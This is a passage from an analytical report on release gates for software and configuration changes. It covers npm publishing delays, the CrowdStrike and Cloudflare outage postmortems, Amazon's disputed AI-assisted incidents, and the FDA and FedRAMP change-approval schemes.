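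Paterson would prefer the registry to hold each new release for a few days before anyone can install it, while scanners and volunteers examine it. The delay would protect people who have never configured anything and give the real maintainer time to notice a release they hadn't made. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. Woodruff agreed that a registry delay would be better, but thought developers would be reluctant to give up instant publication.

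npm has since adopted something close to part of this idea. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) describes a queue where a release stays until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. An attacker with only a stolen publishing key could fill the queue but not release anything from it. There is no fixed delay for scanners, though, and a maintainer whom an attacker has deceived could still approve a bad release. In July, npm also stopped packages from running scripts on installation by default, as Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports. That makes testing a new version less dangerous, although harmful code can still run when the tests load the library.

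### Security fixes

When a new version fixes a security hole, waiting to install it leaves the software vulnerable for longer. Shigeoka (2025), in *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates*, describes a team whose one-day wait blocked an urgent fix until the team added an exception. Dependabot and Renovate therefore propose security updates without waiting. Dependabot also switches off the wait in pnpm and Yarn for those updates, so that the package manager does not block them.

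The exemption covers only fixes that somebody has labelled as security fixes. Maintainers sometimes repair a hole without announcing it, and such a release waits like any other. Whether the harm from that delay outweighs the benefit of waiting depends on how quickly attackers exploit the old version. Suppose a team takes 1,000 ordinary updates a year, one in 20,000 is malicious, and waiting blocks 80% of those. Waiting then prevents an average of 0.04 compromises a year. Suppose ten of the updates also contain unannounced security fixes, each delayed by three days. If the two kinds of attack do equal damage, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of an attack through each unrepaired hole is below about 0.13% a day. One commenter on Brockmeier's article argued that language models now make it easy to work out an attack from a published fix, which would raise that chance.

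The exemption could also give attackers a way around the wait. Another commenter noted that anyone can register a vulnerability, so an attacker might present a malicious release as an urgent fix. Someone replied that an official vulnerability report attracts the attention an attacker wants to avoid. That is probably true in most cases, but a security update still reaches the team without the days of outside scrutiny that other updates get. Even when the update is proposed immediately, the team can wait to merge it until someone has checked that the advisory is genuine and that the maintainers announced the release themselves. That review is more useful than reading a changed version number.

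## CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Amazon: rules rewritten after outages

Attackers have deliberately made dependency updates dangerous, but a routine class of changes can also become dangerous by accident, when a change that looks like all the earlier ones does something new. This happened in July 2024 at CrowdStrike, a security company, and in late 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. AI repair did not cause these outages, but they are relevant because both companies let one class of changes reach every machine with less strict checks than other changes, and both later published what had gone wrong and which rules they changed.

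### Why CrowdStrike tested some updates less

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer.

The sensor receives two kinds of update. One is a new version of the program. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), each new version for Windows goes through tests of its functions, endurance and response to malformed input, as well as Microsoft's certification tests. The other kind, called Rapid Response Content, is a file of patterns for the sensor to look for, which lets CrowdStrike respond to a new form of attack without changing the program.

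The pattern files went through less strict checks. A program called the Content Validator compared each file with a written definition of the permitted fields. But CrowdStrike did not test every new set of patterns in the part of the sensor that would read it, and it did not release the files in stages. Microsoft's certification tests used the latest pattern files at the time, so they could not cover later ones.

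Speed was one reason for this, since a pattern is of little use if it arrives after the attack. CrowdStrike also thought of the files as data, and still says in its analysis that this content "is not code or a kernel driver". That is correct, but code in the kernel reads the data and acts on it, so a new file can make old code behave in a way it never has before.

### The twenty-first field

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor version that could detect abuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. For this, CrowdStrike defined a new type of pattern with 21 fields. Each field could hold either a specific criterion or a wildcard, which accepts anything. But the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with the 21 fields.

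Nothing failed at first, because the sensor did not read the missing value when the last field held a wildcard, which accepts any value. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there, as did the stress test and the first updates that customers received. CrowdStrike released one such update on 5 March and three more between 8 and 24 April, according to a chronology that the consultancy Kepner-Tregoe repeats, and all four worked.

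On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out another update "as part of regular operations" (*Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024). It was the first to put a specific pattern in the 21st field. The Content Validator passed it because the definition specified 21 values. The sensor then looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows. The Hacker News (2024) reported that millions of devices were affected. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

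CrowdStrike's July update was valid under the company's own definition, and the error had been in the sensor since February. Anyone who read the update would have seen an ordinary pattern in a permitted field, so an extra human approval would almost certainly not have stopped it. The account that Kepner-Tregoe repeats makes the update sound malformed by saying that it "provided" 21 fields to a sensor that expected 20.

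### What the clean record covered

Four updates without a failure are weak evidence, consistent with a failure rate as high as 53% by the zero-failure bound. A longer record of the same kind would not have helped, because a record is evidence only about the conditions that the earlier changes sampled. Even 4,000 updates with a wildcard in the last field, each released to millions of computers, would have given CrowdStrike no evidence about what happened without the wildcard.

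This can be added to the earlier arithmetic. Suppose a record supports a ceiling b on the failure rate of changes that resemble the earlier ones, and that a share f of future changes will do something no earlier change did. If the team knows nothing about how those will turn out, the ceiling for the whole class is

(1 − f) × b + f

With b at 1% and f at 2%, the ceiling is about 3%. More clean changes of the old kind reduce b but not f, so the ceiling cannot fall below 2% until the team tests the new conditions or sends those changes through another gate.

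Nobody can test every condition. If each of 21 fields can hold a wildcard or a specific pattern, there are about 2.1 million combinations. But testing each field once with a specific pattern takes only 21 tests, and one of them would have crashed a test machine in February.

### The gates CrowdStrike added

CrowdStrike made these changes within about a month, or set dates for them:

- When CrowdStrike builds the sensor, a tool checks that the code supplies as many values as the definition lists. The tool found no other pattern type with the same fault.
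- The sensor checks the length of the list before it reads from it. It also now supplies all 21 values.
- Automated tests put a specific pattern in every field of every pattern type.
- The Content Validator rejects patterns that need more values than the sensor supplies.
- CrowdStrike tests every new set of patterns before release, not just the first of each type.
- Each update goes to a canary and then to successively larger groups of computers, with a wait at each stage and a rollback if problems appear.
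- Customers can choose where and when they receive the updates.

The checks on the number of values would prevent a repeat of this fault, and testing every field would probably find some similar faults. Staged release is more general because it can limit the damage from faults nobody anticipated.

Staging also delays protection. Suppose it holds back each update by four hours, and each hour costs customers $10,000 in extra break-ins. The delay then costs $40,000 per update. If an outage would cost $1 billion, staging is worthwhile as long as it prevents at least one outage per 25,000 updates. These figures are invented, but the real delay would have to be very expensive to reverse the conclusion.

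### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare's first outage also began with a data file. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that the company uses a machine-learning model to distinguish bots from people, and that the model needs a file listing the features of web traffic to consider. Cloudflare generated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network at once because bot operators keep changing their tactics.

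On the morning of 18 November, engineers changed a database's permissions so that users could see more of its tables. The query that produced the feature file did not specify a database, so it began to list features more than once. The file normally had about 60 features, and the software that handled traffic allowed for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Websites across the network returned errors. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the errors began.

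An older version of the software did not crash, but it gave every visitor a score of zero, which identifies a visitor as a bot. Customers who blocked bots therefore blocked real people too.

A file generated every five minutes goes out about 105,000 times a year. A year without failures would support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 35,000, which is better than almost any class of code changes could show, but that rate would still allow three outages a year. The record would also cover only files generated from the database as it was then. A change to database permissions, which is a different class of change, caused the outage, and no one could have predicted it from the file's record.

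The engineers were changing the database gradually, but this gave no protection because each file went everywhere, regardless of which part of the database had produced it. The gradual change also made the fault harder to diagnose. At first the query sometimes ran on an updated part of the database and sometimes on an old one, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered, and the engineers suspected an attack. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the team did not stop the file until 14:24.

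### Seventeen days later

After the November outage, Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own files as strictly as it checks customers' input. He also promised more kill switches, which turn off a feature everywhere at once, but a kill switch set off the next outage on 5 December.

Cloudflare engineers wanted to protect customers from a newly disclosed security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites, so they raised the amount of each request that the firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025). They released this change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, and since it had no effect on customers' traffic, the engineers turned it off. They made this second change through a global configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

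The engineers followed the standard procedure for the kill switch. They had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then looked for the results the rule would have produced and stopped with an error when it found none. This bug had been in the code for years. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

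The change that looked risky went out in stages, but the one that looked routine had reached the whole network by 08:48, two minutes before the automatic alert at 08:50. A faster alert could have shortened the outage but would have done little to limit its spread. For staging to work, each stage has to last longer than it takes to detect a failure.

Cloudflare already knew about this weakness and had been reviewing its global configuration system since the November outage. It thought the planned changes would have helped during the December outage, but it had not finished them. It then stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to reverse them. A narrower stop in November, covering only instant global changes, would have been awkward for a company that has to react quickly to attacks, but Cloudflare had just seen how much damage such a change could do and had no gate to prevent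 another.

### Configuration treated as code

Cloudflare published its plan, *Code Orange* (2025), on 19 December and gave the work priority over everything else. The plan's main requirement was for configuration changes to go through the same staged release as new software.

Under that process, each team decides in advance which measurements show that a release is healthy, how to roll it out, and what to do if it fails. New software goes first to Cloudflare's own staff and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on the free service. If the measurements get worse, the system reverses the release automatically. Cloudflare had exempted configuration changes from this process because it valued the speed, but it concedes in the plan that near-instant release is "rarely necessary".

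The plan also covered what happens after a bad change gets through. The software that crashed in November could have fallen back on default values, losing only the latest adjustments to bot detection. Emergency access also needed work, because Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products and an outage could lock out the engineers trying to fix it. In the earlier formula for expected damage, the fallback reduces the harm per hour and better access reduces the number of hours.

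### An outage inside the programme

Cloudflare had another outage in February 2026, and part of the programme, which was still under way, caused it. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff used to remove these blocks by hand on request. The programme aimed to replace risky manual work like this with safer automation.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes the replacement, a scheduled task that queried a server for the blocks awaiting deletion. The query left out a required value, so the server returned every block, and the task began to delete them all. An engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Restoration finished at 23:03, about five hours after the first withdrawals. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that work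 meant to improve reliability had contributed to the incident.

People had routinely removed address blocks by hand, but automating the removal was new. Cloudflare's tests and code review had focused on the steps a customer would take, and both had gone well. No test covered a task that changed customers' data without a request. A class of change that people have long made by hand should therefore count as new when software takes it over, even if the steps are meant to be the same.

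The gradual pace limited the damage, since deleting everything would have taken more than three hours. But nothing measured the effect of the first deletions before the task continued. Tuber and Trumic propose a circuit breaker that halts changes that are too fast or too broad. A limit of 20 removals before a pause would have stopped the task in about a minute.

### Looking for first uses

In all four outages, an ordinary program could have detected the unfamiliar part.

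| Outage | What happened for the first time | A check that could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | An update used the 21st field | Compare the fields in use with those in earlier updates |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | The file exceeded 200 features | Reject a file much larger than the previous one |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | The kill switch acted on an "execute" rule | Try the switch on every type of rule |
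| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A scheduled task removed blocks unattended | Pause after a small number of removals |

These checks are easy to identify after an outage. Every change is new in some way, so a program that flagged everything new would send nearly every change through a slower route. A team could flag only differences that cause different code to run or put a value outside its past range, such as a field nobody has used before or a file of unusual size.

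A flagged change should usually go to a test machine before it goes to a reviewer. CrowdStrike's July update looked ordinary to a reviewer but would have crashed almost any Windows test machine.

### What Cloudflare had finished by May

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the programme, which Cloudflare had aimed to finish by the end of March, was complete. The central addition is Snapstone, a system that packages configuration changes, releases them in stages and reverses them automatically if the network's health declines. It can handle data files like the one in the November outage and switches like the one in December. Cloudflare says its internal configuration changes "in most cases" no longer reach the network instantly, so some presumably still do.

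Products now keep the last good configuration when they cannot read a new one. If no old version is available, they either let traffic through with reduced checks or block it, depending on which does less harm. Letting traffic through is sensible for bot detection but might not be for a firewall during an attack.

Cloudflare has also written mandatory engineering rules, and an AI reviewer checks all code against them. One rule bans the command that turned November's oversized file into a crash, except in tests and build scripts. When the reviewer finds a possible breach, the change needs additional human review. The AI reviewer therefore adds scrutiny, unlike the approval systems at Meta and Vercel, which remove it.

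Cloudflare says enforcing these rules earlier would have prevented both 2025 outages by blocking the faulty code before it merged. That is plausible but proves little, because the company wrote the rules after studying those faults.

A year without a major outage would also be weak evidence that Cloudflare has improved. Before November 2025, it had gone more than six years without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic. At a rate of one every six years, there is an 85% chance of a year without one even if nothing has improved. The number of bad configuration changes that Snapstone stopped at an early stage, and the number that went further, would be better evidence, but the May announcement gives neither. Cloudflare could also send a deliberately broken configuration to a test network and check that the release stops. It ran a similar exercise for staff on 7 April, when more than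 200 employees practised using the new emergency access.

### What a first stage can detect

The first stage of a release has to include enough computers for a fault to show up. If a fault affects a share q of computers, a random first stage needs about 3/q computers for a 95% chance of including at least one affected computer. CrowdStrike's fault could crash almost any Windows machine that received the file, so a handful of machines would have been enough. A fault that affects one computer in 10,000 requires a first stage of about 30,000, and the monitoring has to be able to detect a single crash among them.

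The first stage of a rollout is rarely a random sample of users. Starting with staff and free customers limits the harm from a failure, but their settings may differ from those of paying customers. The December fault affected only customers who used both the older software and a particular set of firewall rules, so a first stage without any such customers would not have revealed it.

Some faults also appear only under conditions that may not occur for months. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Chris Woodruff, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage in November 2026 that began with a bug in a July fix. The bug made servers lock up under a certain type of load, which did not occur until the fix had been running worldwide for more than three months. Microsoft says AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. No canary of practical length would have revealed the bug, although a load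 test might have.

### Amazon's disputed approvals

AI tools played a part at Amazon, but accounts differ on how large it was. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an interruption at AWS, the company's cloud business, the previous December. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured access role, which could have led to the same problem with any tool. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and a spokesperson told The Stack that it was "not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon nevertheless made peer review mandatory for access to its running systems. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an agent can do more damage when its user has excessive permissions.

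The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times story about an internal note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the site had four severe incidents in one week. According to the Financial Times, somebody deleted the note's reference to AI before a meeting. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they would not need it. In its own statement, Amazon says that only one incident involved an AI tool, which gave bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

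NDTV, summarising a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a wider rule. For 90 days, two people would have to review each change to about 335 critical systems, and engineers would have to document its approval. This may be consistent with Amazon's denial, since the rule would apply to all engineers, not only those who use AI. The same documents attribute 120,000 lost orders to an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million to another on 5 March. The 5 March outage reportedly followed a change that had bypassed the formal approval process. If so, Amazon needed to enforce that process, because a second reviewer cannot stop a change that is never sent for review.

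### Add a gate, regrade the class or return it to people

After a failure gets past the existing gates, a company can add a gate, move the whole risk class to stricter gates, or require human approval for that class again.

Adding a gate works best when the company understands the cause and software can test for it. CrowdStrike's check on the length of a list adds almost no work to each update and prevents that kind of crash. This class of update stays automated, so if the diagnosis was too narrow, it is still exposed to faults the check doesn't cover.

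Regrading a class is appropriate when an outage shows that it can do far more damage than the company had assumed. One failure hardly changes the estimated failure rate of a file that has been released 105,000 times. But it can greatly raise the estimate of how much damage a failure would do, and the evidence threshold depends on that estimate. Cloudflare regraded its configuration changes when it decided to release them like software, and CrowdStrike regraded its pattern files when it decided to release them in stages. Both kinds of release stayed automatic but became slower.

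Exceptions could undermine regrading, because a company that handles attacks will want to keep a fast route for emergencies. The work on 5 December was urgent as a whole, but turning off the testing tool was a separate change that could have gone out in stages. Each exception should therefore cover a single change, with a stated reason, rather than everything a team does during an emergency.

Returning a class of changes to human review is the quickest response because it needs no new software. It is useful while the cause is unknown or a better gate is unfinished, as at Cloudflare between the two outages of 2025. It would probably have done little to prevent the outages, because nobody could usefully review a file that changed 288 times a day, and the February code had already passed human review.

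People also tire when they repeat the same check. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers the approval model broken because people are inconsistent at repeated checks. This is a reason to keep these reviews few and temporary, and the reported 90-day rule is consistent with that because it covered only the most important systems. If each lost order cost Amazon $5, the outage of 2 March cost $600,000, and a second review costing $50 per change would pay for itself if it prevented one such outage in every 12,000 changes.

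If outages fall during the 90 days, that will be poor evidence that the reviews worked. Four severe incidents in a week is unusual, so the following weeks would probably have had fewer under the old rules too. Counting the serious faults that only the second reviewer found would be a better way to decide whether to keep the rule.

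## Changes approved in advance: rules for medical devices and government cloud services

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare could decide for themselves how to release their changes. A company that makes medical devices or sells cloud services to the US government may need permission from an outside body. Reviewing every change would be slow, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US agencies, lets providers make most changes without permission but requires them to tell their customers about the larger ones.

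Both schemes resemble the *standard change*, an older idea from IT service management, which is the running of an organisation's computer systems. A standard change is a low-risk, well-understood job with a written procedure, such as replacing a failed disk. A manager or committee authorises the procedure once, and staff then repeat it without asking again. Other changes are assessed individually, with a quicker assessment in an emergency. Meta's one-time approval of fixed transformations applies the idea of a standard change to code. Staff have usually made a standard change many times before anyone authorises it in advance, whereas FDA may authorise a change that nobody has made yet.

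### What an FDA plan contains

FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer generally has to resubmit the device for review before making a significant change. This is awkward for AI because a manufacturer can often improve a model by retraining it on new data. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) quotes a 2019 article by Babic and co-authors, who asked whether a regulator should authorise only the version it evaluated or also allow an algorithm that keeps learning.

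FDA proposed a middle course that year, and Congress put it into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. If FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without another submission. The current guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which follows a December 2024 version. Unlike the law, the guidance is not binding.

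In the December 2024 text, FDA recommends that a plan have three parts.

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. It also states whether software or people will install the change, how often, and whether every device will get the same version.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the tests and acceptance criteria in advance and links them to each change on the list.
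- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them would do together.

FDA wants the list to be short and specific, and every change must keep the device within its intended use. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting the same kind of image from another make of scanner, and improving results for a patient group that previously had too little data. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals or clinics.

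FDA will consider plans in which software installs the changes automatically, though it suggests that manufacturers limit what such updates can do. It also allows different versions at different hospitals. That could make a device more accurate for local patients, but each of 50 local versions would need its own testing, much like each of PagerDuty's fifty groups of changes.

### A patient monitor with fewer false alarms

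One of FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

The new model must reduce false alarms by a statistically significant amount and keep its sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes it detects, within a set margin of the original device's. If it passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, documents the change and releases the model without FDA reviewing it first.

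FDA leaves the numbers blank in this example. Suppose the original device detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points, so the manufacturer has to show that the new model detects at least 87%. If the new model detects exactly 90% of the episodes in the test, the lower end of the 95% interval is

0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / n)

where n is the number of episodes. Treating the original 90% as exact, the manufacturer needs 385 episodes to bring this up to 0.87. A model that is just as good as the original would score below 90% about half the time, and would then fail, so a sensible manufacturer would collect more. With a margin of one point, the minimum rises to about 3,460.

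This evidence threshold differs in kind from 299 clean changes because the manufacturer has to meet it for each new model, however well earlier updates turned out. The evidence is therefore about the change itself rather than similar changes, which helps when retraining can produce a good model one month and a worse one the next.

As with a mixed class of changes, the average can hide a decline in one group. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% for a group of patients that accounts for 5% of episodes, overall sensitivity falls by only two points. A large enough test would still show that the model was within the margin. FDA therefore suggests that manufacturers evaluate high-risk groups separately. But 385 episodes would include only about 19 from this group, too few to estimate its sensitivity to within ten points.

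Now suppose the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the manufacturer needs a new submission. Although the model may well be better than the old one, the plan covers detecting instability, not predicting it, and contains no method for testing predictions.

Three of FDA's other examples place the boundary in similar ways.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
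|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving results directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | Making the same change but testing it against a different reference standard |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to find more of them, and supporting more X-ray machines | Looking for collapsed lungs as well, even with equal accuracy |

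The ventilator case is the strictest. A reference standard is the answer the manufacturer treats as correct when it scores the model, such as the verdict of a panel of doctors. The change was in the plan and may have been safe, but the manufacturer could not follow the agreed test method. FDA had judged that method rather than the finished model, so there was no longer a basis for approving the change in advance.

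*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes a software update that followed the same pattern. The software, Fibresolve, helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. Before release, the developers compared the new version's subgroup results with the previous version's.

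### When a change fails its own criteria

FDA recommends that the protocol state that if a change misses its criteria, the manufacturer will record the failure and not implement the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the computer that ran the test.

Without a rule like this, a manufacturer could keep retraining until a model passed. If it tries 20 models that all fall slightly short of the required sensitivity, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same test data makes this worse, because developers gradually learn what scores well on it. FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent that, but sets no limit on the number of attempts.

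Another danger is a series of small declines, which Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call *bio-creep* in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. If each update may be up to three percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could reduce a device's sensitivity from 90% to 75% without failing a test. Feng and colleagues found that some simple approval policies offer no guarantee about error rates, and designed others that do, but only when the patients and the source of the data stay the same.

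The patient monitor's plan avoids most of this by comparing every new model with the original device, so the permitted losses do not add up. FDA also recommends a comparison with the latest version, which would catch an update that lost an earlier improvement. The law contains a similar safeguard for the many new devices that reach the market because they are equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a plan, the new device must be compared with the version that FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. But once FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission, that version can become the new standard of comparison, so some creep is still possible over many years.

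A manufacturer that releases a change despite a failed test has departed from its plan. The law then generally treats the device as "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seek to seize it or obtain a court order. FDA doesn't set a number of failed tests after which a manufacturer would lose its plan. This is defensible because each new model has to pass on its own, but repeated failures would still be a warning, as they are for code.

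FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after release, and asks whether they have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

### Why few devices have a plan

Most manufacturers of AI devices do not use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one, and 15 of those were in radiology. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Health Forum*, called the low uptake a "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

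The 2024 figure may be low partly because FDA did not finalise its guidance until December of that year. Cost may be another reason. As an invented example, suppose a plan costs $150,000 to prepare, each later submission it avoids would have cost $100,000, and half of the planned changes turn out to be both worthwhile and good enough to pass. The manufacturer then has to plan three changes to break even. A plan clearly has little value to a manufacturer that rarely updates its device or cannot predict its next update.

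*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* objects that a change plan approved in advance helps only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it submits the device, and that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee them. This limit is hard to remove, because FDA can approve a change in advance only if someone can describe it and say how to test it. Generative AI will probably make the problem worse, since acceptance criteria are harder to write for a device that produces free text than for one that sounds an alarm. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

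Outsiders also have trouble judging the evidence. FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the testing methods and the required performance, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. In the study of 2024 devices, only 77 of the 168 summaries gave any information about patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 26 covered race or ethnicity. Those figures are for all devices, not just the ones with plans. Still, if a summary doesn't say who was in the original tests, a doctor has little way to tell whether a retrained model might have got worse for some patients.

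The European Union is taking a similar approach. Its AI Act will require a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, except for changes the provider defined in the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be. This is a serious gap, because "retrain the model to improve accuracy" could cover almost anything. FDA's approach of linking each change to its own test is a reasonable way to fill it. A proposed reform of the EU's separate rules on medical devices would also introduce predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The regulatory affairs society RAPS reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for these plans.

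### FedRAMP's three categories

Cloud services change far more often than medical devices, and their providers could hardly list every change in advance. Until 2026, providers had to request permission to make a significant change for their government customers. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (February 2026) announced that they could give notice instead.

The current version, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), took effect as an option in July. New services on 20x, FedRAMP's newer certification route, already have to follow it. Other services must follow it from 1 January 2027, with a grace period for those that FedRAMP has already certified. An October update changed only the references to federal security controls.

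A significant change is one that is likely to have a substantive effect on the security or privacy of a system. The provider, not FedRAMP or the agency, decides which category it belongs to, by asking these questions in order:

1. Would it move the service into a different certification class? If so, it needs a new assessment, and notice is not enough.
2. Is it something the provider does regularly and routinely? If so, it is *routine recurring*.
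3. Would it alter the service's risk profile, or require major new design work and extensive updates to its security assessments? If so, it is *transformative*.
4. Anything left over is *adaptive*.

The requirements for each category are as follows.

| Category | Examples | Notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, new firewall rules, normal fixes to code | None | A record of how the provider categorised the change |
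| Adaptive | An update with known breaking changes, or a swap to a similar database | Within 10 business days after finishing | An impact analysis, a check that existing functions and security settings still work, and a summary of any new risks |
| Transformative | A new infrastructure supplier, or an AI feature that uses agency data in a new way | Initial plans 30 business days before starting and final plans 10 before, then within 5 of finishing and within 5 of completing verification | An impact analysis with updates at each stage, any new risks, and the security assessment report if there is one |

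Every notice must also explain the category and name the person who approved the change. If a transformative change involves any security decisions that need human judgement, the provider should have an outside assessor review the plan first.

FedRAMP notes that routine changes are often fully automated and may happen without human intervention, and its examples include code "that applies normal fixes and improvements". Most of what a repair agent produces would probably fit this category. FedRAMP gives no example of replacing human approval with an AI reviewer, but a provider would have difficulty calling that routine the first time, because it changes how the provider works, not just the code.

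In an emergency, the provider can make any significant change at once, even a transformative one, and supply the notices and assessment afterwards. This keeps a security fix from having to wait six weeks for a notice period to end.

### What notice can and cannot do

FedRAMP favors notice over permission because it says that having to ask the government before improving a product was one of the largest incentives for providers to build a separate version for government customers. Such a version may receive improvements and security fixes later than the commercial one.

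Permission also adds little safety if the person giving it cannot find the fault. An agency official who reads a summary of a database migration is unlikely to find a bug in the migration. But the official may know something the provider does not, such as that the agency depends on a feature the provider is about to remove. Advance notice lets the official raise such problems nearly as well as a permission requirement would, as long as the provider listens. If it does not, the agency can reconsider whether to use the service, but moving to another in 30 business days would be difficult.

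The obvious objection is that providers classify their own changes. Calling a borderline change adaptive instead of transformative saves at least six weeks, and calling it routine also avoids the notice. As with Vercel's low-risk label, rating a change too low is a hard mistake to notice because nobody outside the company hears about the change.

The main safeguard is that providers must keep records of how they categorised changes and show them to FedRAMP on request. This is stricter than FedRAMP's draft definitions of 2025, which did not count routine changes as significant. The safeguard helps only if somebody reads enough of the records. If 2% of a provider's "routine" changes belonged in a higher category, an auditor would have to read about 149 randomly chosen records of routine changes for a 95% chance of finding one that was miscategorised.

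The categories also depend heavily on whether a kind of change happens regularly, and CrowdStrike's outage shows the weakness of this approach. FedRAMP's list of routine changes includes updates to the patterns that a security program looks for. CrowdStrike's July 2024 update would therefore have needed no notice, even though it was the first to use the 21st field. These rules also do not require staged release for any category.

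### Two defaults for an unfamiliar change

FDA and FedRAMP differ most in how they treat a change that doesn't match any existing description. A device manufacturer has to assess a change that is not in its plan under the ordinary rules, and needs a new submission before release if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FedRAMP treats an unfamiliar change to a cloud service as adaptive unless it meets the tests for a transformative change. The provider can make an adaptive change first and then report it within two weeks.

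The difference in potential harm justifies much of this. A ventilator program that recommends the wrong setting can injure a patient before anyone reverts the change. A cloud provider can undo many mistakes within minutes, but it cannot undo a leak of agency data. FedRAMP partly accounts for this by treating new uses of agency data by AI as transformative. Adding another model to an approved AI service is only adaptive if it doesn't expose that data to new services.

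Under both schemes, the company makes the first judgement about a change. A device manufacturer decides whether the change fits its plan or is too minor to need a submission, and a cloud provider decides which category the change belongs in. FDA encourages manufacturers to ask when in doubt, and one that judges wrongly may be selling its device illegally. The notification rules for cloud services set no consequence as severe for a provider that chooses the wrong category.

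Meta raises a runbook's limits in return for a good track record, but neither of these schemes gives more freedom for past success. Successful updates do not entitle a device manufacturer to make a new kind of change. For a kind of change to count as routine under FedRAMP, the provider must make it regularly, but no particular share of those changes has to have succeeded.

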